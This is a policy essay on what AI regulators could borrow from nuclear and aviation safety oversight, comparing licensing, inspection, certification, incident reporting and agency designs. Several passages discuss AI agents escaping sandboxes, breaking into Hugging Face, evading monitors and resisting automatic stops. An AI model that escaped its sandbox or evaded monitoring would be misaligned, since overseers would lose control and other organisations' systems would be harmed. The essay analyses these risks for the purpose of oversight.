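Critics say the NRC made nuclear plants so slow and expensive to license that companies stopped building them. Trump made this charge in Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025. According to POWER Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order's preamble contrasts the 133 civilian reactors authorised for construction between 1954 and 1978 with the two that have entered commercial operation since. It also suggests that the NRC, which charges applicants by the hour, had a reason to prolong its reviews. Joe Dominguez, who runs the largest US operator of nuclear plants, said at the signing that companies were "answering silly questions, not the important ones" (NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*).

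Excessive caution can also cause deaths. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's output from a large plant. If strict licensing leads a country to burn coal instead, reactor safety statistics don't count the people who die from the pollution.

The evidence that regulation was the main cause is weaker. About a dozen already licensed reactors closed in recent years because they struggled to compete with cheap natural gas. The NRC also licensed several new reactors in the 2010s that companies never built, and the owners of two in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after spending billions. Slow reviews surely raised costs, but even with faster reviews, reactors would still have had to compete with cheap gas.

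Trump's order requires the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to weigh economic and national security benefits alongside safety. A year later, the NRC had issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. In March 2026 it adopted a new licensing route, Part 53, which makes probabilistic risk assessment central to emergency planning and to deciding which equipment matters most for safety, according to Campbell (2026) in *Navigating Nuclear*. In October it allowed applicants to reuse test data from reactors built for the energy and defence departments.

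Some critics think these changes are too timid. In July the NRC proposed dropping its requirement to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable," but it kept the underlying assumption that any dose carries some risk. Reason's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* (2026) complained that the proposal would save only $9.53 million a year.

Others fear that the NRC is losing its independence and its ability to check plants. Nilsen saw an internal document proposing to cut annual inspection hours by 40%, although resident inspectors would stay. The NRC is also losing experienced staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows". The agency told critics of its October rule that it would still review every application independently and had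 not lowered its standards.

The committee that first proposed numerical safety goals will also have a smaller role. Under a rule published on 17 November, it would focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and stop reviewing licence renewals, as The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

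Deadlines seem a reasonable answer to slow reviews. The instruction to weigh economic benefits is riskier, because it gives the NRC part of the AEC's old job of promoting nuclear power, which Congress had separated from regulation. Cutting inspections at the same time makes mistakes in a faster review harder to catch. An AI regulator could avoid having to choose between speed and safety by having firm deadlines from the start and enough staff to meet them.

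### What researchers have taken from the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern weapons or an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hatz describes a newer group, on safety regulation within one country, as "quite optimistic". These works typically recommend that developers show in advance that their risks are below set limits, and several call for a single outside body with a clear mandate and deep technical expertise.

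Hatz also lists reasons to be careful when comparing AI with nuclear technology. AI is software that changes quickly, and its inner workings are opaque. Private companies have led its development, while governments controlled nuclear technology at first. Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and what counts as safe may be unclear. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because researchers can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is true, but somebody drafting a law has to know which tools would work.

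### Tools that carry over well

Regulators can license AI in stages without knowing how often models fail. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that developers first notify the government of large training runs and later submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Regulators could eventually approve runs in advance and decide whether a risky model may be released. His plan assumes that the most capable models will keep needing huge, visible data centres, and he accepts that it would be much less compelling if that changed.

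The incidents of July 2026 suggest adding an approval stage between training and release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so approval before release would have come too late. The closest equivalent to starting up a reactor is probably the first time a developer gives a new model tools and a possible route to a network.

The main difficulty is speed, because an 18-month review would take longer than many models stay at the frontier. The NRC's practice of matching the review to what is new would help. A regulator could examine a new kind of model fully and spend only a few weeks on a modest update to an approved one. The regulator would need a good test for telling the two apart, since a small change in training can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

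Resident inspection also carries over well. Two inspectors at a developer could read the alarm records, check that the list of running copies is current, and watch a live drill. They might have connected OpenAI's early warnings before testing resumed, but only if they had seen the right logs and understood them. They would need access to computer systems more than to buildings, and governments would have to compete with the developers for qualified people.

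Emergency classes could give developers and governments a common language. The right-hand column below is one possible adaptation.

| NRC class | At a reactor | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may have slipped, but nobody expects a dangerous release | An agent tries to cross a monitored boundary and fails |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or may have | An agent leaves its sandbox but stays on the developer's network |
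| Site area emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed, or probably will | Agents are active in another organisation's systems |
| General emergency | The core is melting or about to melt, and the containment may fail | The developer cannot stop the system or account for every copy |

The break-in at Hugging Face would have been a site area emergency on the nuclear scale, but a 15-minute deadline for classifying it would have helped little, because OpenAI's monitoring took eight days to flag anything. Reactors have instruments designed to show when something is wrong, and an AI developer has to build the equivalent before it can classify an emergency on time.

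Emergency exercises carry over to AI most easily, because a developer can cut off real agents and restart them the same day, while a nuclear operator has to simulate the accident.

### Tools that carry over badly

Probabilistic risk assessment needs a list of the ways a system can fail and a rate for each. For AI models, nobody has a complete list, and the rates measured on one model may not apply to the next. A model that looks for ways around its controls is also more like a saboteur than a worn-out pump, and the NRC left sabotage out of its draft goals because it couldn't measure the risk.

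Parts of the method still work for the equipment and staff around the model. For example, a developer can measure how often its automatic stop fails. If the stop works in 60 drills out of 60, the developer can be about 95% confident that it fails less than one time in 20. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than one time in 1,000 would take about 3,000 drills without a failure, which is feasible if software runs them. These figures apply only to conditions like those in the drills, so they are weak evidence of how the stop would perform against a model that is trying to prevent it.

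The problem with limits per reactor is worse for AI because a developer can run many copies of a model. If one session in ten million ended in a serious escape, a developer running a million sessions a day would have an escape every ten days on average. Any numerical limit for AI should therefore apply to the total risk from everything a developer runs.

Defence in depth is useful for AI, but the barriers are harder to make independent than in a nuclear plant. A developer might have a second copy of a model monitor the first, but both could share a weakness, just as one flood can disable two generators. It is better to combine network limits that don't depend on any model's judgement with a person who can cut the power.

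Planning zones carry over least well, because they are based on the assumption that harm spreads from a known place and weakens with distance. Agents in a data centre can reach a company on another continent as easily as one next door. A more useful zone would cover the organisations whose systems the agents could get into and the services that would stop if the model went offline. The developer could list these in advance and include the organisations in its drills, but it would have to keep revising the list as customers connected the model to new systems.

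## What aviation safety regulators do, and what carries over to AI

Thousands of aircraft can share one design, much as many copies of an AI model share one set of weights, so one flaw can put them all at risk. Aviation regulators therefore approve designs as well as individual aircraft, and can order a repair to every aircraft of a type. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this, with more than 1,300 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists in its certification service. Like the early nuclear regulator, the FAA once had to promote its industry as well as regulate it. Congress removed that duty in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people.

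### From a design to an airline

Type certification is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design, required before aircraft of that design may enter service. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes the steps. The manufacturer presents the design, and the FAA decides which rules it must meet, writing special conditions for features that existing rules do not cover. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance with each rule, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. FAA staff check the results, inspect prototypes and oversee flight tests before issuing the certificate. Certification takes five to nine years for a new type and usually three to five for an amended version of an existing one.

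The type certificate covers only the design. To build copies, the manufacturer needs a production certificate, which requires an audit of its quality system. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the holder can then obtain an airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft without further proof. An airline needs its own approval, covering areas including pilot training and maintenance, because people can fly or repair a sound aircraft badly.

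The FAA's powers continue after approval. Under *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), in the online code of federal regulations (eCFR), the FAA issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. The directive can require inspections, repairs or limits on use. An airline breaks the law each time it flies an aircraft that doesn't comply, even if someone has since modified the aircraft. Anyone may propose a different remedy that is acceptably safe.

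In serious cases the FAA can ground an entire aircraft type. In 1979 it suspended the DC-10's type certificate for 37 days after an engine tore off a DC-10 in Chicago and the plane crashed, killing 273 people. In 2013 it grounded the Boeing 787 for about three months because of overheating batteries, although nobody had died.

### One in a billion

FAA rules sort failures by how bad their effects would be, and the worst have to be the rarest. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large aircraft, gives these limits:

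| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed likelihood | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew can't reliably cope, or a few people die | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

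"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the failure to happen during the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type. The figure of one in a billion comes from British work on Concorde. In the 1960s, officials reckoned that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one per ten million hours. Adding up every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that there were at most 100 catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share:

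1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour

In a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, a single kind of failure exactly at the limit would cause one accident every 20 years. A hundred such kinds would cause five accidents a year. Real aircraft have far fewer accidents, presumably because most failures are well below the limit. The FAA does not treat the limit as a target for accidents.

The figure also doesn't match the words well for a fleet of this size. The fleet would fly 1.5 billion hours in 30 years, with about a 78% chance of at least one accident from that single kind of failure. For a type with 500 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, the chance over the same 30 years would be only about 4%. The FAA therefore won't accept a calculation alone if experience suggests that the failure can occur.

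Regulators separately require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. With very narrow exceptions, designers have to assume that any one part could fail on any flight, however unlikely that is. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid fitting a backup by calculating that a part has a low probability of failure.

But backups can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a main system and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, and mechanics check the backup every 1,000 hours. When the main system fails, there is about a 0.5% chance that the backup has already failed. Both will be down about once in 20 million hours, which is 50 times the maximum rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. Checking every ten hours would reduce this to once in 2 billion hours. The FAA's rule *System Safety Assessments* (August 2024) requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of such combined failures and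 to make the necessary checks part of the aircraft's mandatory maintenance.

### Separating the investigator from the regulator

A crash may be partly the regulator's fault, so a different agency investigates it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot write safety rules or ground aircraft. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress moved the agency out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 because it believed an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from any other agency.

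The U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations* gives the secretary, whose department includes the FAA, 90 days to answer each recommendation and allows the secretary to refuse it. The Code also bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages over the accidents they cover. This probably makes witnesses and companies more willing to cooperate, and victims can still sue using other evidence.

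By August 2024 the NTSB had issued more than 15,500 recommendations. Recipients had implemented 82% of the roughly 12,700 that were closed, or about 67% of the total. That is a good record for an agency that cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations, though the figures don't show how long the changes took.

Some safety recommendations took a very long time to produce rules. In 1999, after a rudder malfunction had probably caused a Boeing 737 crash that killed 132 people, the NTSB recommended that future airliners have reliable backups for moving the rudder. The FAA responded with a rule in 2024, 25 years later. European regulators had adopted corresponding requirements in steps between 2003 and 2020. For 737s already in service, the FAA ordered a redesigned rudder control in 2002. Regulators can evidently issue a directive about a known fault much faster than a general rule.

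### Confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about the approach. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly missed the same ground after making a similar mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The FAA started a reporting programme the next year so that airlines could share such warnings. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's staff remove identifying details before sharing what they learn.

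The FAA may not use a report against the person who filed it unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the agency learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided the pilot filed a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot has had no other in the previous five years. The programme has received more than two million reports. They are good for finding problems but poor for estimating how common those problems are, because people choose what to report.

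### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has let people outside the agency do part of its certification work since the 1920s. Under its current programme, a manufacturer can set up a unit of its own employees to check compliance on the FAA's behalf. The FAA says that it has never let companies certify their own aircraft and that this delegation multiplies the technical expertise available, claims that came under scrutiny after the 737 MAX crashes.

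Boeing applied in January 2012 for an amended certificate for the 737 MAX, based on the previous 737, and the FAA completed the certification in March 2017. The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was unusually high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without action by the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

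Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. A major failure only has to happen less than once per 100,000 flight hours, and the ban on catastrophic single failures doesn't apply to it, so MCAS was allowed to rely on one sensor. During testing, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised how far it could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

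FAA pilots and engineers had flight-tested the flight controls, including MCAS, so the agency knew the system existed. But it left approval of the MCAS safety assessment to Boeing's unit. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know how much the system had changed, and they agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond but did not name MCAS. In December FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 MCAS forced down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing another 157 people.

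China grounded the MAX the next day, and the European Union followed a day later. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, then grounded it on 13 March after new evidence linked the two crashes. The FAA's three-day delay matters less than the three months before the second crash, when it already had its analysts' estimate. Other countries normally rely heavily on the certificate from the country of design, under a system coordinated by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), but in March 2019 it was valuable that they were willing to disagree.

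US airlines could not fly the MAX for 20 months. The corrected MCAS compares readings from both sensors and activates only once each time the nose rises too far, and pilots have to train for it in a simulator.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. The FAA must approve the people a company chooses to do certification work on the agency's behalf. It must also review the assumptions behind critical design features, including how pilots will react, before it delegates approval of those features. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA follows the act by asking manufacturers to document failure modes and pilot response times clearly. Since 2022, companies have also had to investigate every allegation that managers interfered with delegated staff, who may speak to the FAA at any time.

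The results have been mixed. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because bolts were missing. Nobody died, and this time the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. The NTSB later blamed Boeing's training and supervision of factory workers and criticised the FAA's oversight. An expert panel required by the 2020 act made 53 recommendations to Boeing and the FAA in February 2024.

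In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations around the time of that accident. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve an aircraft the member considered non-compliant. The proposed fines equal about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue, which was $66.5 billion. The same month, the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft in alternate weeks, a task the FAA had taken back for the MAX in 2019.

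### Certifying a model that keeps changing

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites aviation as an industry that rejects manufacturers' own assurances and requires independent certification and continuing safety management. After the 737 MAX, the claim that aviation rejects manufacturers' assurances is too generous. The requirement for continuing safety management is more useful for AI because, as the paper notes, testing before release is occasional, while users and attackers keep changing. It also cites a survey in which fewer than half of organisations actively monitored the AI systems they used.

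A type certificate applies to a fixed design, and it is not obvious what the design of an AI system includes. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that regulators should look beyond the trained model, because capability increasingly depends on how people run it. Tools, memory and extra computation for each answer can all make the same weights more capable. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one system may take only 10²⁴ in another that generates many answers and reasons for longer.

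An AI certificate would therefore have to cover the weights, tools, computation and safeguards together. It could also limit the permitted uses, as an aircraft's flight manual limits speed and altitude. A model might be approved to write code in a sandbox but not to operate an electricity network. Regulators would also need to define each party's role, because a developer often designs, copies and operates its model, while a customer who connects it to company systems is more like an airline.

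Such limits would give less assurance for AI than they do in aviation. An aircraft that flies well at two similar speeds will almost certainly fly well at the speeds in between, so a manageable number of tests covers a wide range of conditions. But an AI model can behave well on two similar tasks and badly on a third.

Hours of testing are much easier to accumulate on a model, however. Showing by testing alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, with 95% confidence, takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft would need more than 3,000 years to do this, but a million copies of a model would need about four months. The result would hold only for tasks like those in the test. A million copies running all year could also cause about nine catastrophes and still meet the aviation limit, so that limit, like a limit per reactor, would be far too loose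 at that scale.

The FAA's method for reviewing changes looks more promising because the FAA, like the NRC, matches the review to how much is new. It asks at a minimum how a modification affects the existing safety assessment. The answer can be a short statement that the assessment still applies, an entirely new plan, or something in between. The MAX shows the danger of this method, since Boeing was amending an old design when it added MCAS and then changed MCAS late. Many small updates can also add up to a very different model, so an AI regulator should compare each update with the last version it examined in full.

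### Assuming that the model will fail

The ban on catastrophic single failures carries over to AI better than the one-in-a-billion figure because it doesn't depend on knowing any probabilities. A developer would assume that its model could at any moment do something harmful that nobody intended, and would then have to show that this alone could not cause a catastrophe. It would do the same for failures of the monitor, the network restrictions and the officer on duty. All agents running on the same weights should count as one part, because they can fail together.

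The 2024 rule on hidden failures is also relevant, because a monitor that has stopped working can look the same as one that has found no problems. If faults in an automatic stop appear at random and only a test reveals them, testing it daily instead of every 100 days makes it about 100 times less likely to be broken when staff need it.

But a developer could avoid the ban by underestimating severity, as Boeing did with MCAS. It might rate an internal test like the one behind the July break-in as low-risk because no customer can reach the model, and then build weaker barriers around it. An outside reviewer with little time should probably check the severity ratings before the calculations.

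Airworthiness directives would also suit AI fairly well. The FAA needs to find only an unsafe condition to issue one, so they are close to the milder power that the FRONTIER Act lacks. With that power, a regulator that heard OpenAI's agents had reached the internet in training could have ordered other developers to check for the same problem. The FAA's directives cover products of one design, so an AI version would have to cover different models with a similar weakness. Such directives would do little for models whose weights are already public.

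### Leaving checks to the developer's staff

An AI regulator could hardly avoid delegating some work. CAISSI's budget is too small to pay for anything like the FAA's 1,300 specialists, and a developer's staff know an unreleased model better than any outsider. Aviation's safety record also gives delegation some support. The FAA delegated extensively between February 2009 and January 2025, and in that time no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. But the record is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it excludes the two MAX crashes, which happened to foreign airlines.

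Delegated staff in aviation check designs against standards that engineers have refined for decades. AI has few comparable standards, so a developer's employees would often have to decide what counts as safe as well as check for it. They could reasonably run tests the regulator had already specified, such as drills of the automatic stop. The regulator itself should rate severity and assess new capabilities and late changes. The value of the FAA-style regime Anthropic has proposed for frontier models would depend heavily on this division of work.

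The reforms since 2020 would be worth copying, especially the FAA's say in appointing delegated employees and those employees' right to contact the agency directly. They would probably protect employees' independence less well at an AI developer, where many employees own shares whose value depends on the next release. Fines would also have to be much larger than those proposed for Boeing.

### Learning from small failures

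Aviation became safer partly by learning from accidents that nobody had foreseen. The industry survived even the worst crashes and could apply the lessons. Loss of control over an AI system might not leave anyone able to do the same, so AI developers need to learn as much as possible from near misses. This works only if near misses have the same causes as large failures.

The events of 2026 suggest that small AI failures sometimes precede large ones. What OpenAI's staff saw in May was a small version of the July break-in, but as with the United flight in 1974, the warning didn't reach the people who most needed it in a usable form. But a system that deliberately evaded its monitors might produce no small failures until it was ready for a large one. With such a system, a long period without reports would be very weak evidence of safety.

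A confidential reporting system for AI could copy NASA's role as a neutral recipient of reports, but it would have to protect people differently. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence because the FAA issued it. AI engineers have no such licence. They are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement, so only a law protecting people who report from their employers would help. Removing names would also conceal less, because with so few frontier developers, one technical detail could identify the company. Some reports might help attackers or future models, so the full versions should probably go only to the developers' security staff and the government.

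The NTSB's separation from the FAA needs less adaptation for AI. An agency that had approved a model would have a reason to overlook its own part in an accident, which is the best argument for a separate AI investigation board. A rule against using the board's reports in damages suits would also make developers less afraid to hand over their logs.

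## Choosing the legal form, funding and staff of an oversight body

The US nuclear and aviation regulators each have a statute, a steady income and hundreds of specialists. No US body for AI has any of these yet. People who want to create such a regulator disagree about whether it should be a commission, an office in a government department, or an industry body under government supervision. The European Union already has an AI office with legal powers.

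Five questions help to compare them:

- Can a president or minister who dislikes a decision replace the people who made it?
- Do the companies pay for the body, write its rules or hire its staff afterwards?
- Can it recruit people who understand frontier models?
- Can it act within weeks?
- Can it refuse a model, so that the developer has to stop?

### CAISSI as a warning

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, does badly on most of these questions. It belongs to the Commerce Department and examines unreleased models from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* It has only $10 million a year. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of getting it, and the replacement, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology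 (NIST), has also been its acting director since then.

CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. Congress began asking why in August, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The company Scale did release a chemistry test on 28 October through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But that benchmark is a test for others to run, so it doesn't tell the public what CAISSI found when it examined a model.

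CAISSI's staff now answer partly to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By 8 November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

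Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, and they may be right. But a finding that embarrasses a company the president favours may now need approval from his own staff, and CAISSI publishes so little that outsiders can't check whether it was approved.

### A commission whose members the president can fire

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a five-member body with a chair. Cass Sunstein is a Harvard law professor who oversaw the review of federal regulations in the Obama White House. He has no obvious commercial stake in the plan, but it reflects his White House work in that the commission might generally have to weigh costs and benefits when it makes rules. It could also investigate, demand regular reports, impose fines and issue emergency orders. Sunstein is unsure whether AI companies should fund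 the commission or whether it should license models, so his plan largely leaves open whether it could refuse to approve one.

The usual argument for a commission is independence. For 90 years, Congress could create commissions whose members the president could remove only for good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended this on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission. It held, by six votes to three, that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president, who can therefore dismiss them at will. Making binding rules for companies, judging cases against them and suing them all count as executive power, and an AI commission would do at least some of these.

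On the same day, the court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection from dismissal without cause because of its "distinct historical tradition", but a new AI commission could hardly claim such a tradition. Sunstein suggests that a president might publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause, but concedes that nobody could enforce the promise.

Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists some options Congress still has, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present and more than a simple majority to act. If a commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to act, the president's three can't make a decision alone. But the president can dismiss the other two, which leaves the commission with too few members to act.

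Requiring developers to get the commission's approval before they release a model would protect the commission better than almost any rule about removing its members. An empty commission would then block every release, giving the president a strong reason to fill the seats. If developers can instead release models unless the commission acts to stop them, the president can remove that check by emptying the commission.

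Without job protection for its members, a commission could be as slow as a committee and have little of the independence that was supposed to justify it. Five members would still be harder to pressure quietly than one, since any of them can publish a dissent. A new agency would also be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up, according to Thomas (2026) in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*.

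### An office inside a department

The FRONTIER Act would instead create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives has the Commerce Secretary appoint this official and doesn't mention a Senate vote. The office would have 180 days, a short deadline for a federal regulator, to write rules on developers' safety frameworks, on licensing outside assessors, and on which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The official could refuse or revoke an assessor's licence but couldn't refuse a model, and only the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model.

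The bill's supporters want a single national standard. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backs it, contrasts it with a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Jay Obernolte's office. Developers would also gain from having one set of rules. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed the requirement for outside reviews.

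*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office" with fewer resources than the earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have given CAISSI. The prediction is hard to dismiss given the year CAISSI has had. An official with 180 days to write three sets of rules needs lawyers and engineers from the first day.

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up an AI testing programme in the Energy Department. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the programme would have to start within 90 days. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that didn't comply could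 not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The ban applies only to developers that don't cooperate, so it is a weaker power to refuse than it sounds. According to Biometric Update, a company that cooperated fully and got an alarming report could apparently still release its model. The department would have to propose a permanent system, possibly including licences, within 360 days, so the sponsors seem to have seen the programme as a first step.

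The Energy Department runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers and knows how to keep weapons secrets, which is an advantage in testing models. But Thomas objects that it has no regulatory culture and would see every question in terms of energy. The Energy and Commerce proposals would also leave the final decision with a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss.

### An industry body under supervision

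In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. It is a private organisation funded by the industry, but brokers have to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Congress has used similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a version for AI on 14 July 2026. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

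Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, with the new body reporting to the SEC. Wall Street wanted protection from AI-driven hacking, and developers wanted predictable treatment after the government had restricted Anthropic's models and pressed OpenAI to change one of its own. It was unclear how the body would be funded, and Trump hadn't reviewed the plan. By early October, Bloomberg was reporting that Trump backed voluntary audits, while Bessent called on the industry to police itself.

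Hassabis has an obvious interest in his plan, since his company would be a leading member of the oversight body. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI praised the plan, as did Elon Musk. Companies that rarely agree may all be welcoming their future regulator because they expect it to be either competent or lenient.

The best argument for this form is that it could hire well and the president couldn't fire its board. Thomas, a recent Harvard Law School graduate who proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, gives the most detailed design. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and only the board could remove a member. If the body failed to write a rule its government supervisor had requested, the supervisor could write its own. Models used only inside a company would also have to pass safety tests, which matters after the break-in at Hugging Face.

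But the supervisor would also approve every rule and the budget, and could veto new governors. Since the president controls the supervisor, he could block almost anything the body tried to do, even if he couldn't choose its board. The body's power to refuse a model would also have limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision, and an AI body that tried to keep a model off the market could be challenged on the same grounds.

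Industry influence is the bigger worry. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, compare companies that fund their own evaluators with the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They also warn of "composition drift", in which public board members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, so one public governor siding with industry would tie a vote and two would give industry a majority.

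Thomas replies that rivals want each other scrutinised, so some company will always favour enforcing a given rule. This argument holds for rules that hurt one developer more than another, but not for rules that all of them dislike, such as a long wait before release. FINRA also oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can withstand opposition from any one of them, which would be much harder for an AI body with six large members.

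In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that backed the Kill Switch Act, accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules but wants the government to have the final say. It argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write the rules that bind them.

### The European AI Office

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. No US body matches its legal powers to test models and keep them off the market. The Commission's interest is partly commercial, because it wants a single set of rules across 27 countries.

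Members of the Commission may not take instructions from national governments, which gives the office better protection from any one government than an American agency now has. But the Commission also negotiates trade, and most frontier developers are American, so a decision to block a US model could easily become part of a tariff dispute. The people who regulate AI don't control that negotiation. A separate agency would be better protected from trade disputes.

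Staff may be the tighter limit. In 2024 the Commission planned for more than 140 staff across the whole office, many of whom would work on matters other than frontier models, and it pays them on official scales. The office has also moved cautiously. Three months after its powers took effect, it was still sending questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers don't need the office's approval before releasing a model, and the law gives it little power over a model that a company uses only internally in California. The Commission has not yet tried to restrict a model, so it is unclear whether it is willing to use that power.

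### Which form does best

| Form | Independence from government | Independence from industry | Expertise | Speed | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Weak since June 2026, but dissent is public | Fairly good | Needs special pay rules | Slow to create | Only if Congress adds licensing |
| Commerce under secretary | Weak | Fair | Poor without a proper budget | Rules in 180 days | Over assessors, not models |
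| Energy programme | Weak | Fair | Good at computing, new to regulation | Tests in 90 days | Over developers that won't cooperate |
| Supervised industry body | Best of the US options | Weakest | Best | Probably fast | Possible, subject to supervisor and courts |
| European AI Office | Fairly good | Good | Limited by official pay | Slow so far | After release, in Europe only |

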